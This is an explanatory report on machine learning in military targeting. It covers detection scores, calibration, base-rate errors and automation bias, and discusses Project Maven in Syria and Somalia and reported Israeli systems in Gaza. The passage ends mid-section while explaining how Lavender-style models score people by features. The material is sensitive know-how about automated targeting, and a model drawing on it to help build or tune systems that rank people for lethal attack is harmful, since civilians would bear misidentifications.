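# Machine cognition in military targeting and command: AI sensing, AI recommendations and human decisions

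## What machine cognition means, and how a recommendation differs from a decision

In military targeting and command, machine cognition is the use of machine learning to sense, perceive and recommend actions. Machine learning programs pick up patterns from data, whereas older programs followed rules that people wrote. Armed forces use machine learning to search drone video for vehicles, merge reports from many sensors into one map, and list possible targets for officers to consider. These uses are part of command and control, which covers both commanders' exercise of authority over forces and the systems they use to do it.

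Sensing is the collection of data, as when a camera records light or an antenna records a radio signal. A model, which is a program produced by training, perceives by turning the data into labelled objects and giving each a score. Software makes a recommendation when it ranks the objects, or possible actions against them, and proposes some of them to a person. The recommendation has no authority of its own. A decision is a commitment to act by someone who has the authority to refuse and the duty to answer for the result.

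These steps do not require understanding, although the word "cognition" suggests it. A system that labels and ranks vehicles performs them whether or not it understands what a vehicle is. Walker and Smeddle (2024), in *How do human-machine teamed decision-makers make decisions?*, a note for the British Ministry of Defence, argue that present AI systems gain and retain knowledge without understanding it as people do. Philosophers dispute what such understanding would require, but the definition does not depend on the answer.

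### From drone image to approved target

Suppose a drone flies past a missile launcher standing under trees beside a supply depot. The drone's camera sends back frames, each a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, along with the time, its position and the angle of the lens. This step is only sensing. Someone chose where the drone would fly, and later steps cannot recover from these frames anything outside the camera's view.

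A detection model then searches each frame. In a common design it draws a box round every candidate object and computes a raw score, z, for each class on a fixed list. It then converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(class) = exp(z of that class) ÷ sum of exp(z) over all classes

Suppose the raw scores for the box under the trees are 3 for "launcher", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "bus". Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8. Dividing each by that total gives 0.84 for "launcher", 0.11 for "lorry" and 0.04 for "bus". The operator's screen shows the box marked "launcher, 84%".

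That figure is a confidence score, and a tired officer may well read it as the chance that the object is a launcher. The score equals that chance only if engineers have calibrated the model, which means checking, on images whose contents they know, that about 84 of every 100 boxes with that score contain launchers. The formula also forces a choice among the listed classes, so if those are only launcher, lorry and bus, the model must label a mobile crane as one of the three.

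A model's calibration can fail when the scene changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a detector flags 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles. In test images where half the vehicles are launchers, about 95% of its flags are right. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, 10,000 vehicles produce 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the flags are right.

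The labelled box passes to a decision-support system, software that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to people who decide. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Developers have since shifted from writing rules by hand towards training on data. The system compares the box with other records, such as an intercepted radio signal or last week's vehicle tracks, and ranks it against other candidates. One simple method multiplies the probability of each label by a value that the staff has assigned to that type of object. If launchers count for 10 and fuel trucks for 4, the launcher at 0.84 scores 8.4 and a fuel truck at 0.95 scores 3.8, so the launcher ranks higher even though its label is less certain. An officer who sees only the ranked list may not know who chose those values or when.

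The list feeds into the targeting cycle, the sequence of steps armed forces follow to find, check, approve, attack and assess targets. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine, divides the cycle into six phases, which can overlap. For the launcher, they would run roughly as follows.

1. *Objectives, guidance and intent.* The commander sets priorities and the criteria for identifying targets, and settles who may validate a target or approve the list of priorities.
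2. *Target development and prioritization.* Analysts study the launcher as part of a larger system of crews, fuel and command posts. One part of the force, such as the air component, then nominates it. A target nomination is a proposal for attack that nobody has yet approved.
3. *Capabilities analysis.* The staff compares the available weapons and other means with the parts of the target that matter most.
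4. *Commander's decision and force assignment.* With the launcher on the approved list, the staff assigns forces to it.
5. *Mission planning and force execution.* A unit plans the attack in detail and carries it out.
6. *Combat assessment.* Analysts work out what the attack did, and their findings shape the next round.

A machine output can enter at several of these points, as an object to investigate, a place in the ranking, or a weapon to match with a target. Old information can enter there too. Each American regional command keeps a database of targets related to its plans, and can give a subordinate commander a ready list with target folders attached. The depot may have been in such a database for years before the launcher arrived.

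How officers target the launcher depends on how much time they have. If it seems likely to stay, they can use deliberate targeting, which schedules attacks on targets already known to be there. If the crew starts the engine, the launcher becomes a target of opportunity and falls under dynamic targeting, which means answering the same questions in less time, normally within the current 24-hour period.

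One of those questions is what makes the launcher a target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as an entity or object "that performs a function for the adversary" and that someone is considering for engagement or other action. The image model labelled a shape, so it could give the same label and the same 0.84 to a wrecked launcher or one that friendly troops had captured. In a reservation to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the United States says it defines a target more narrowly than the alliance does. NATO's definition covers any area, structure, object, person or group on which a capability can create an effect.

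### A loose term and its rivals

Military doctrine has no settled definition of "machine cognition", and people use it and related terms loosely. An early related term comes from Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which the Pentagon's research agency began to fund in 1963. One reading of the initials was "machine-aided cognition", meaning that the person thinks and the machine helps.

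Brachman headed an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In his speech *Systems That Know What They're Doing* (Brachman, 2002), he called for systems that would no longer simply react to inputs but would become "truly, in a word, cognitive", knowing things and acting on what they knew. With support from his office, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) tried to list the ingredients of "integrated cognition" as a framework for assessing existing designs.

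DARPA described a more practical aim in its budget document *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2010). Under the heading "Cognitive Computing Systems", it promised to turn data from many sources into "actionable information for commanders and warfighters", with large savings in manpower. A month later the agency announced Mind's Eye, a programme in machine "visual intelligence". *Basic Research, Lethal Effects (2024)* reproduces some of the actions that DARPA wanted a machine to recognise, including a vehicle approaching a checkpoint and a person leaving a building. Recognising these actions is perception as this report uses the term, which covers labelling events as well as objects. The trade press used "cognitive" even more loosely. AFCEA's *Rethinking Cognition* groups computer vision, machine learning and language processing as "cognitive technologies".

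The computer scientist Hussein Abbass gives the shortest current definition of AI, "the automation of cognition". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) adopt it in *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter Abbass co-wrote, because it is simple and does not tie AI to human intelligence. The definition is too broad for targeting, where much depends on which part of cognition a system automates.

The US Defense Department's definition, which the same chapter quotes, is closer to the three steps. It describes machine-based systems that perceive environments, abstract those perceptions into models and use the models to formulate options. But it also describes these systems as making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which treats all three as the same kind of output. An engineer can harmlessly say that a thermostat "decides" to turn on the heating, but in targeting this usage obscures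 the disputed difference between a recommendation and a decision. This report therefore uses "decision" only for an act by a person with authority.

Hepworth and colleagues also point out that some AI only describes, and any definition has to allow for this. A system that fuses sensor data into a shared picture of the battlefield senses and perceives, in the terms used here, but recommends nothing. It still influences what the commander thinks. Wood and colleagues would drop the word "AI" from these debates as far as possible, since a criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another. Naming the step a system performs partly follows their advice.

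Other writers extend cognition to include the people who work with the machine. Layton (2025), in *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, calls what happens between officers and software a "shared cognition" and treats the team's agency as the sum of human and artificial intelligence. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, describes cognition as redistributed across people and machines. Both rest on the idea of distributed agency, that the capacity to act can belong to a whole group of people and tools rather than to any one member.

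This description is hard to fault, since pilots, analysts, engineers and the people who wrote a value table all helped to put the launcher at the top of the list. Layton also draws a useful lesson from it, that designers can give more weight to the human or to the machine and should choose deliberately, because otherwise the factors a machine can count may crowd out the rest. His suggestion that such software helped push the war in Ukraine towards static fighting is weaker, and he calls it "conceivable, but unprovable". Treating the officer and the program as a sum becomes a problem when something goes wrong, because an inquiry can question an officer about a strike and a court can try one, but neither can do this to an officer and a program combined.

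### Can a machine orient?

The oldest argument over how much of this work to automate uses terms from air combat. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, wanted to explain why American F-86 pilots in the Korean War had, by the usual count, shot down ten MiG-15s for every F-86 lost, although the two aircraft were roughly equal. *Cognifying the OODA Loop* (Szeligowski, 2018) summarises his answer, which was that the Americans could see better from their cockpits, could change manoeuvre faster, and had trained on a larger stock of possible moves. Boyd generalised this into a loop of four activities: observe, orient, decide and act.

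Orientation means making sense of a situation by drawing on inherited instincts, culture, earlier experience and new information. Boyd thought it the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Sensing is plainly part of "observe", while perceiving and recommending extend into later stages. Wood and colleagues describe decision-support systems that build a coherent picture for the observe and orient stages and then rank courses of action, which are the candidate plans a staff prepares for a commander to choose or reject.

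Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, objects that AI cannot reliably complement people in understanding the strategic environment, let alone replace them. He argues that models infer from past data, while an enemy reacts, breaks the rules and invents new ones. Training data are scarcest for the situations with the highest stakes, such as a nuclear crisis, for which there is little except simulations. People handle new situations with experience and abductive reasoning, the search for the explanation that best fits an odd fact. Commanders also face some questions that can't be answered from data, such as which national interests are worth soldiers' lives.

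Johnson accepts that automation can speed up navigation, logistics and the collation of open sources, where information is good and the judgements are predictable. But he doubts that militaries could keep to a division in which machines predict and people judge, because habit, bureaucratic inertia and the pressure to move first all weaken it. A system that selects what an officer sees has already influenced the officer's judgement, particularly when the screen does not show that anything was left out.

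Defenders of automation start from human weaknesses. Szeligowski, an American naval officer writing at the Naval War College four years before Johnson, wanted to automate "orient" and "decide". He describes a submarine officer at a periscope, who sees only a narrow field and must judge from experience whether a ship on the horizon is dangerous. An officer without that experience may not recognise the danger. He also recalls the naval battle of Guadalcanal in 1942, where some American ships had the new radar but the command could not, or would not, use its data. He argues that more sensors make this worse, because people miss critical data or wait for more, and their errors grow as reports move up the chain of command. Szeligowski quotes Boyd's view that "Machines don't fight wars" and replies that machines have improved exponentially since. There is official interest in speed too. Johnson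 cites a Pentagon report that calls for AI to help forces sense and make sense of events faster than an adversary, and writers in the Chinese military's newspaper who expect AI to automate the loop.

Szeligowski's examples show that people orient badly when data pour in, but not that a machine would orient well. Guadalcanal is weak evidence for that, since the radar worked and the failure lay in what people did with it. Johnson's 2022 claims about the limits of machine skill rested partly on systems that played StarCraft and flew simulated dogfights, and should be read as a judgement on that generation of software. His points about missing data and a commander's aims hold up better, because a more capable model does not by itself supply either. If the army holding the depot handed it to an aid agency last week, a system with that report in its records could raise an alarm, perhaps sooner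 than a busy analyst would. Without the report, the system will still put the launcher at the top of the list with the same score, and somebody has to be in a position to question that.

### What a decision contains

Staff officers made recommendations to commanders long before software did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still distinguish recommendations from decisions when they assign the staff judge advocate, the military lawyer on a commander's staff, to advise on the law in "joint target recommendations and decisions". A ranked list from a machine takes the place of a human proposal, and either one must be followed by a decision before anyone may attack.

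The first difference is authority, which can be traced to the commander's guidance at the start of the cycle, where the commander settles who may validate and approve. Australian doctrine, as quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, lists responsibility, authority and accountability as what a commander has, and deciding and leading as what a commander does. A program that ranks the launcher first has none of the three, and a person who ignores its ranking is not disobeying an order.

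A decision to attack also contains a legal judgement. In its reservations to NATO's doctrine, the United States notes that its own intelligence, operations and legal staff must review targets to ensure that they meet military objectives and comply with the law of war. The score of 0.84 is relevant to one fact in that review. It does not show who is sleeping in the building next to the launcher, or whether the harm to them would be excessive relative to the military gain. An engineer could not settle the legal question by picking a stricter threshold, because allies disagree about what the law requires in cases of doubt. The NATO text presumes, in case of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not contributing to military action, but the United States rejects any such legal presumption.

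An arrangement with a human in the loop, in which a person must approve before anyone acts on the system's output, formally gives that person the power to refuse. To use it, the person needs time, some evidence besides the score, and a command that does not punish refusal. Walker and Smeddle give the example of a driver who doubts the navigation system and can easily check it by looking out of the window for the street name. The officer reviewing the launcher may have no such independent check. If the screen shows only the picture that the model has already labelled, a second look will catch some mistakes about what the picture shows but very few about its context.

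Walker and Smeddle suggest that one can measure a person's accountability by their ability to justify a decision, take responsibility for mistakes and learn from failure. An officer who approved a strike only because the launcher was first on the list can explain how the strike happened but can't justify it. Here a machine's recommendation does differ from a colleague's. A superior can ask the analyst who nominated a target how she knew, and can remove her for carelessness. Software may also print an explanation, but nobody can discipline it for carelessness.

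### When a recommendation becomes the decision in effect

An officer can have all these powers without using any of them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Johnson takes the term from Skitka and colleagues (1999) and explains the bias as a way to reduce mental load under stress. He also reports that people defer to machines more as a task becomes harder and more rushed, and dynamic targeting is rushed by definition.

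A recommendation has in effect become the decision when reviewers approve wrong outputs about as often as right ones. Careful and careless approvals look the same from outside, because both end with the same click, but they differ in how the reviewer treats errors.

In a hypothetical example of the test, a system produces 900 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones. The reviewer always rejects 5% of the right ones, out of caution or by mistake, and so approves 855 of them. The result of the test then depends on how many of the 100 wrong ones the reviewer rejects.

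| Wrong ones rejected | Wrong ones approved | Right ones approved | All approvals | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 855 | 950 | 10.0% |
| 25% | 75 | 855 | 930 | 8.1% |
| 90% | 10 | 855 | 865 | 1.2% |

In the top row, the reviewer has rejected 50 recommendations and can cite them all as proof of diligence, but the approved list still has one error in ten, the same rate as the machine's list. The review helps a little at 25% and removes most of the danger at 90%, with the same loss of good targets.

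The general rule is easiest to state in odds, the number of wrong items for each right one:

odds of error after review = odds before review × (approval rate of wrong items ÷ approval rate of right items)

Before review, the odds that a recommendation is wrong are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Both reviewers approve 95% of correct recommendations. The one who stops a quarter of the errors multiplies the odds by 0.75 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.79. The one who stops nine in ten multiplies the odds by 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.11. If a reviewer approves wrong and correct recommendations at the same rate, the factor is 1, and the review reduces the number of strikes without lowering the proportion that are wrong.

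A high approval rate alone therefore proves little. A reviewer working with a better machine, one that makes only 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations, might catch all 10 and still reject 5% of the correct ones. That reviewer would approve about 94% of the recommendations, slightly more than the 93% approved by the reviewer who let 75 errors through. Speed is also indirect evidence, because some checks take longer than others. Twenty seconds may be enough to see that a proposed target is a bus and reject it, but is probably too little to find out who lives next door to a target.

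The comparison requires someone to establish afterwards which outputs were wrong, and in war this may happen late or never. It can be done in exercises, because the organisers can plant errors and count how many the reviewers miss, but they must first define an error. If only false labels count, a reviewer can pass the test while approving an unlawful attack on a correctly identified launcher, so unlawful and out-of-date proposals should count too.

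Even a good result covers only the machine's recommendations. In a second form of automation bias, people overlook what the system failed to flag. If no model labelled the clinic behind the depot, it will not be among the 1,000 recommendations, and a reviewer who rejects every wrong one may still never learn that the clinic is there.

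## Project Maven's image recognition in Syria and Somalia

Project Maven began because American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed far more video than analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, wanted software to search the video first. For a demonstration, one of his colleagues paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, liked the demonstration and approved the project in April 2017.

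*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) takes this history from Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026). Most public knowledge of the early programme comes from that book, because the budget is classified and reporters cannot get the records through freedom-of-information requests. Manson conducted hundreds of interviews, many of them with people who built or used the software, and Kraus notes that some interviewees may have given her a selective account.

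The original software only perceived, labelling objects in a camera's images. The Maven Smart System, a later platform that combines data and proposes targets, uses those labels as one input among many, as the think tank CSIS explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

### How a network learns to draw a box

People first go through drone footage frame by frame, drawing a box round each object and labelling it with a class, such as "person" or "lorry". Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book.

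Engineers use these images to train a neural network, a program that passes the brightness and colour of each pixel through many layers of multiplication and addition. The multipliers, called weights, usually start as random numbers, so the network's first boxes are useless. For each training image, the software compares the network's boxes and classes with the ones that people supplied. A common measure of the error in the class is:

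loss = −ln(score that the network gave to the correct class)

If the object is a lorry, the loss is 0.17 when the network gives "lorry" a score of 0.84, and 2.21 when the score is only 0.11. A second term measures how far the edges of the network's box are from those a person drew. The software works out whether a small change in each weight would raise or lower the total error, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many passes through the images, the network's boxes come close to the human ones. Engineers then test the network on labelled images they kept out of training.

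The resulting program returns a box, a class and a confidence score for each object it detects. It can learn only distinctions that people have labelled and that are visible in the images. A tank looks different from a lorry, but a lorry full of fighters may look exactly like one full of farm workers.

The small size of the objects makes the task harder. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then headed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), compared the task with checking faces at an airport passport gate. He said a traveller's face fills about 80% of the gate camera's view, while the object his agency seeks in a satellite image fills about 0.02%. In a million-pixel image, that is about 200 pixels, or a square about 14 pixels wide.

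Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's first algorithms in Somalia assessed each video frame separately. They might detect an object in one frame but not in the next, so the boxes flickered on and off. The software also marked nearly everything in view. The analysts found it distracting and soon stopped using it. Maven then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work beside them, and they reconsidered even the shape of the marker, because a filled blob could hide a weapon on a man's shoulder that an empty box would leave visible.

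### Misses and false alarms

Engineers set a minimum confidence score, called a threshold, and the operator's screen shows only the network's boxes that reach it. With a threshold of 0.50, the box around an object that scores 0.54, 0.47 and 0.52 in three successive frames will appear, vanish and reappear in a fraction of a second. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would keep that box on the screen, but would also add more boxes around rocks and shadows.

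The trade-off between missed targets and false alerts is worse when the objects soldiers are looking for are rare. Suppose 100,000 vehicles pass through a region, 100 of them are hostile, and the hostile ones look different enough for a network to learn the difference, which is a generous assumption. A detector that finds 90% of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 will produce 90 true alerts and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts will be right. The middle row of this table shows that case, and the other two show what might happen if engineers moved the threshold. All the numbers are invented.

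| Threshold | Share of hostile vehicles flagged | Share of others flagged | Hostile vehicles missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 5% | 2 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 10 | 999 | 8.3% |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 40 | 100 | 37.5% |

Even at the high setting most alerts are false, and the detector now misses 40 hostile vehicles.

Before any alert, the odds that a vehicle is hostile are about 1 to 1,000. An alert at the middle setting is strong evidence and multiplies those odds by 90, but that raises them only to about 9 to 100, so the vehicle is still probably harmless.

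The best alert threshold depends on how people use the alerts. A low threshold makes sense for soldiers who fear an ambush if each alert only prompts an analyst to look again, because a false alert then wastes just a few seconds. But false alerts can get people killed when someone treats them as findings.

A detector that looks only for vehicles has a different problem. In this example, even a perfect one would draw 100,000 boxes, all correct, and 99.9% of them would surround harmless vehicles. Better image recognition could not lower that percentage, because identifying something as a vehicle does not show that it is hostile.

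### When the scene changes

A network learns whatever patterns separated the objects from their backgrounds in the training images, and those patterns may no longer help if the background changes. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, because people there walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Somalia, early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses. The following year in Afghanistan, they labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings.

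Objects are also harder to recognize when their appearance changes. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models had not been adapted to snow, and they struggled with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. The American team gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight, which helped. Enemies also disguise objects on purpose. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He was describing his own industry's systems rather than Maven, but camouflage affects any system that relies on cameras.

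A strict threshold protects operators only if the model's confidence falls when its accuracy does, which may not happen. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting model, unconnected with these two cases, was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its stated confidence was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. A threshold of 0.80 would have let every mistake made at 90% confidence reach the screen.

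The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures describe software that is now at least two years old, and they do not show how often it drew boxes around nothing of interest.

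According to Manson's book, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre it assessed long after it reached Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometres would leave people with 10,000 false detections to dismiss.

Officials have since talked mostly about speed. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the delay in running the models had fallen by 80% in a year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported him saying that one targeting cell had cut its time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise. His agency also created formal criteria for evaluating its models and a standard "model card", and MeriTalk reports that one of the first two models to gain accreditation came from Maven. Accreditation shows that a model met the criteria, but outsiders would need the error rates on its card, broken down by terrain and weather, to judge how far to trust its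 detections.

Other evidence favours the software. During a live raid, one of its algorithms marked a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. On another occasion, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd, 40 seconds after the man had walked into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. Detecting a bystander that much sooner could save his life, but the team tested only one clip and already knew the shepherd was in it. The test also does not show how many other objects Maven would have marked, competing for the analyst's attention.

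### The van at Barisha

Spotting the shepherd gave the Americans a reason to hold fire. In Syria, according to Manson, an attack came just after the detection of something people had missed.

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance focused on the compound. Citing Manson's book, Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Shabibi identifies the vehicle as a van carrying Barakat Ahmad Barakat and his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo.

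Barakat, who survived, says the three had finished a day's work at an olive press and his friends were driving him home by the shortest route, through Barisha. They did not know that Baghdadi was there or that American troops had landed. "Suddenly I felt something hit us," he says in NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). The men fled the van and came under fire again. Both friends died. Barakat lost his right hand, and surgeons later amputated part of the arm.

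The US military rejected his claim that they were civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said that the van "displayed hostile intent, came toward us, and it was destroyed". In 2020 Pentagon investigators concluded that the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots.

NPR sued for the investigators' confidential report and obtained a redacted copy. At 11:26 p.m., troops saw the van approach an intersection where they had fought combatants moments earlier. It turned towards the compound, with American soldiers about 344 metres ahead, and no one tried to ward it off as it drove 165 metres. At 11:27 an aircraft fired across the road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, and then hit the van. The road was unlit, and NPR calculated that even at 15 miles per hour the driver would have had two or three seconds to react.

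Several separate conclusions led to the attack or later served to justify it, and only one of them came from a machine.

| Conclusion | Who reached it | Basis | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a vehicle | Maven's model | Pixels in the video | The van was there |
| It is a threat | US troops | It drove towards them and did not stop after warning shots | The shots came seconds before the strike |
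| It carries weapons | A US pilot | An apparent second explosion after the first hit | Investigators could not tell what had exploded |
| It fired on the helicopters | A US defence official, citing "initial reports" | Early accounts from the raid | An official wrote in 2020 that there had been no shooting from the van |
| The men were combatants | Pentagon investigators | The troops' assessment that night | Central Command found no record of the intelligence annex that its analyst had recommended |

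The military has a case for the troops because it was dark, they had just been in a fight at that intersection, and they had fired two earlier volleys near the village to keep civilians indoors, although Barakat says he saw none. Ryan Goodman, a former Defense Department legal adviser, told NPR that the investigators concentrated on whether the troops had acted reasonably on what they knew. To settle the separate question of whether the dead men were civilians, the investigators needed at least to speak to the survivor, but they apparently never contacted him. Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the Pentagon, calls the strike a misidentification.

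Central Command opened a second review after NPR's reporting and told NPR in 2024 that it was close to a final determination. According to Shabibi, it never released the results.

Maven's role was narrower than Shabibi's phrase "AI-powered attack" suggests. The published accounts do not indicate that the model labelled the van hostile or proposed attacking it. The model correctly identified the van as a vehicle, which an accuracy test would count as a success. This is not a plain case of automation bias either, since nobody accepted a false output. The weakness of the evidence against Barakat suggests that his account is right. If it is, the error lay in what people inferred from the vehicle's position and movement.

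The detection may still have mattered. NPR's account of the file describes troops watching the van and doesn't mention software, which fits Manson's version if the software's detection box first made someone look. Such a box points out an object to people who expect danger, but doesn't show where the object came from or who is inside. Without it, the troops might have noticed the van too late to fire, or noticed it at closer range and fired sooner, but no public evidence shows which.

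### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike cannot show whether Maven made civilian harm more or less common, so Shabibi compared strikes in Somalia from the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with strikes from the two years after. The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, published his analysis in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, from which the deaths per strike below are calculated.

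| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of deaths more than tripled, but most of the rise was associated with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. Of the 54 additional deaths, roughly 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike.

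The change in the share of harmful strikes could also easily be due to chance. The shares are one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) and one in five of 153 (about 31). They differ by about six percentage points, with a standard error of about five.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. The Intercept (2019) reported that US attacks in Somalia had at least tripled under Trump by March 2019. Shabibi acknowledges these other causes. They would be expected to increase both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike even without the software.

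Maven could have caused some of the additional strikes, since its purposes included finding more targets and speeding up attacks. The number of deaths per strike would not show that effect, so the total matters too. But the software's arrival in December 2017 does not mark when people began to rely on it. The special operators in Somalia found it useless at first and disconnected it. Even after a contractor persuaded them to try again, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus. Such an inaccurate tool is unlikely to have been the main cause of 89 more strikes, at least in its first months.

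The record of deaths also has weaknesses. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. Airwars took over the record in spring 2019, and its nine-month review found much more reported civilian harm than earlier tallies had (Airwars, 2020). Reviewers in 2019 could look into recent strikes while memories were fresh, which may have made the earlier period look safer than it was. The totals also depend on which strikes count as American. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. Shabibi's two minimums total 104 for just four years, probably because he includes alleged strikes that the Airwars range leaves out.

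The comparison therefore cannot show that Maven caused the rise in deaths. That would require a strike-by-strike record of whether Maven had marked the target and whether anyone had acted on the mark. Researchers could then compare those strikes with others under the same rules and in similar terrain. Iraq and Syria cannot serve as a comparison without Maven, because it reached them in the same month. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), the Airwars version of the article, notes that the number of strikes Maven aided there remains classified. He concedes that without such disclosure it is "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI across enough cases.

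His claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm is better supported. Palantir, the company behind the later platform, told him that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somalia figures do not support that claim, but they do not refute it either, because deaths might have risen further without the software.

In 2021, a US drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team later wrote that they would have been alive if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Software that found every person in the frame might have given the crew a reason to stop. But the military justified the strike by citing a secondary explosion, as it had at Barisha, and later admitted that it was wrong. Detecting more people would not by itself have corrected a false belief about explosives.

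## The Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza

Maven's early models labelled visible objects, but in Gaza, Israel reportedly used software to estimate whether a person belonged to an armed group, which a camera cannot show. The war there began after fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed the territory, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting 240.

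Most public knowledge of the software comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of what they said.

### People, buildings and phones

According to the officers, Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be an active member of the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It draws on surveillance of most of the territory's 2.3 million people. Officers choose a cut-off, and everyone rated above it becomes a potential target.

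The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other objects as possible targets. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024) describes it as a tool that combines separate datasets and suggests objects for an analyst to investigate. According to press reports cited by Human Rights Watch (2024), the targets it proposes include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas.

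Less is known about how the Gospel works. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, reported after the Gospel's first operational use in 2021 that the system had data on targets but lacked data on things that were not targets, because analysts had thrown away the material they rejected. A model trained on such data has few examples of harmless buildings that look suspicious.

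"Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people on the target list and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm the technical details. It also warns that phone location is too imprecise for this purpose, and that people in a war often change phones. Even when the tracking is accurate, the alert may be for a man Lavender listed by mistake, who is at home with his children.

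### Scoring by resemblance

In 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture about a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or something built on the same technology, and identifies the method as positive unlabeled learning. Engineers start with a list of people whom intelligence officers already believe to be militants. They have no list of people known to be harmless, so everyone else is unlabeled. The model learns which features are more common on the list than off it, then searches for them in the rest of the population.

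A 2021 book by the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, gives examples of such features, including being in a chat group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. A simple model would compare how common each feature is among known militants and among other people. Suppose 40% of known militants change phones every few months and 8% of other people do. Changing phones that often then multiplies a person's odds of being a militant by five. If 30% of known militants and 3% of others share a chat group with a known militant, that feature multiplies the odds by ten. If the features are independent, having both multiplies the odds by 50.

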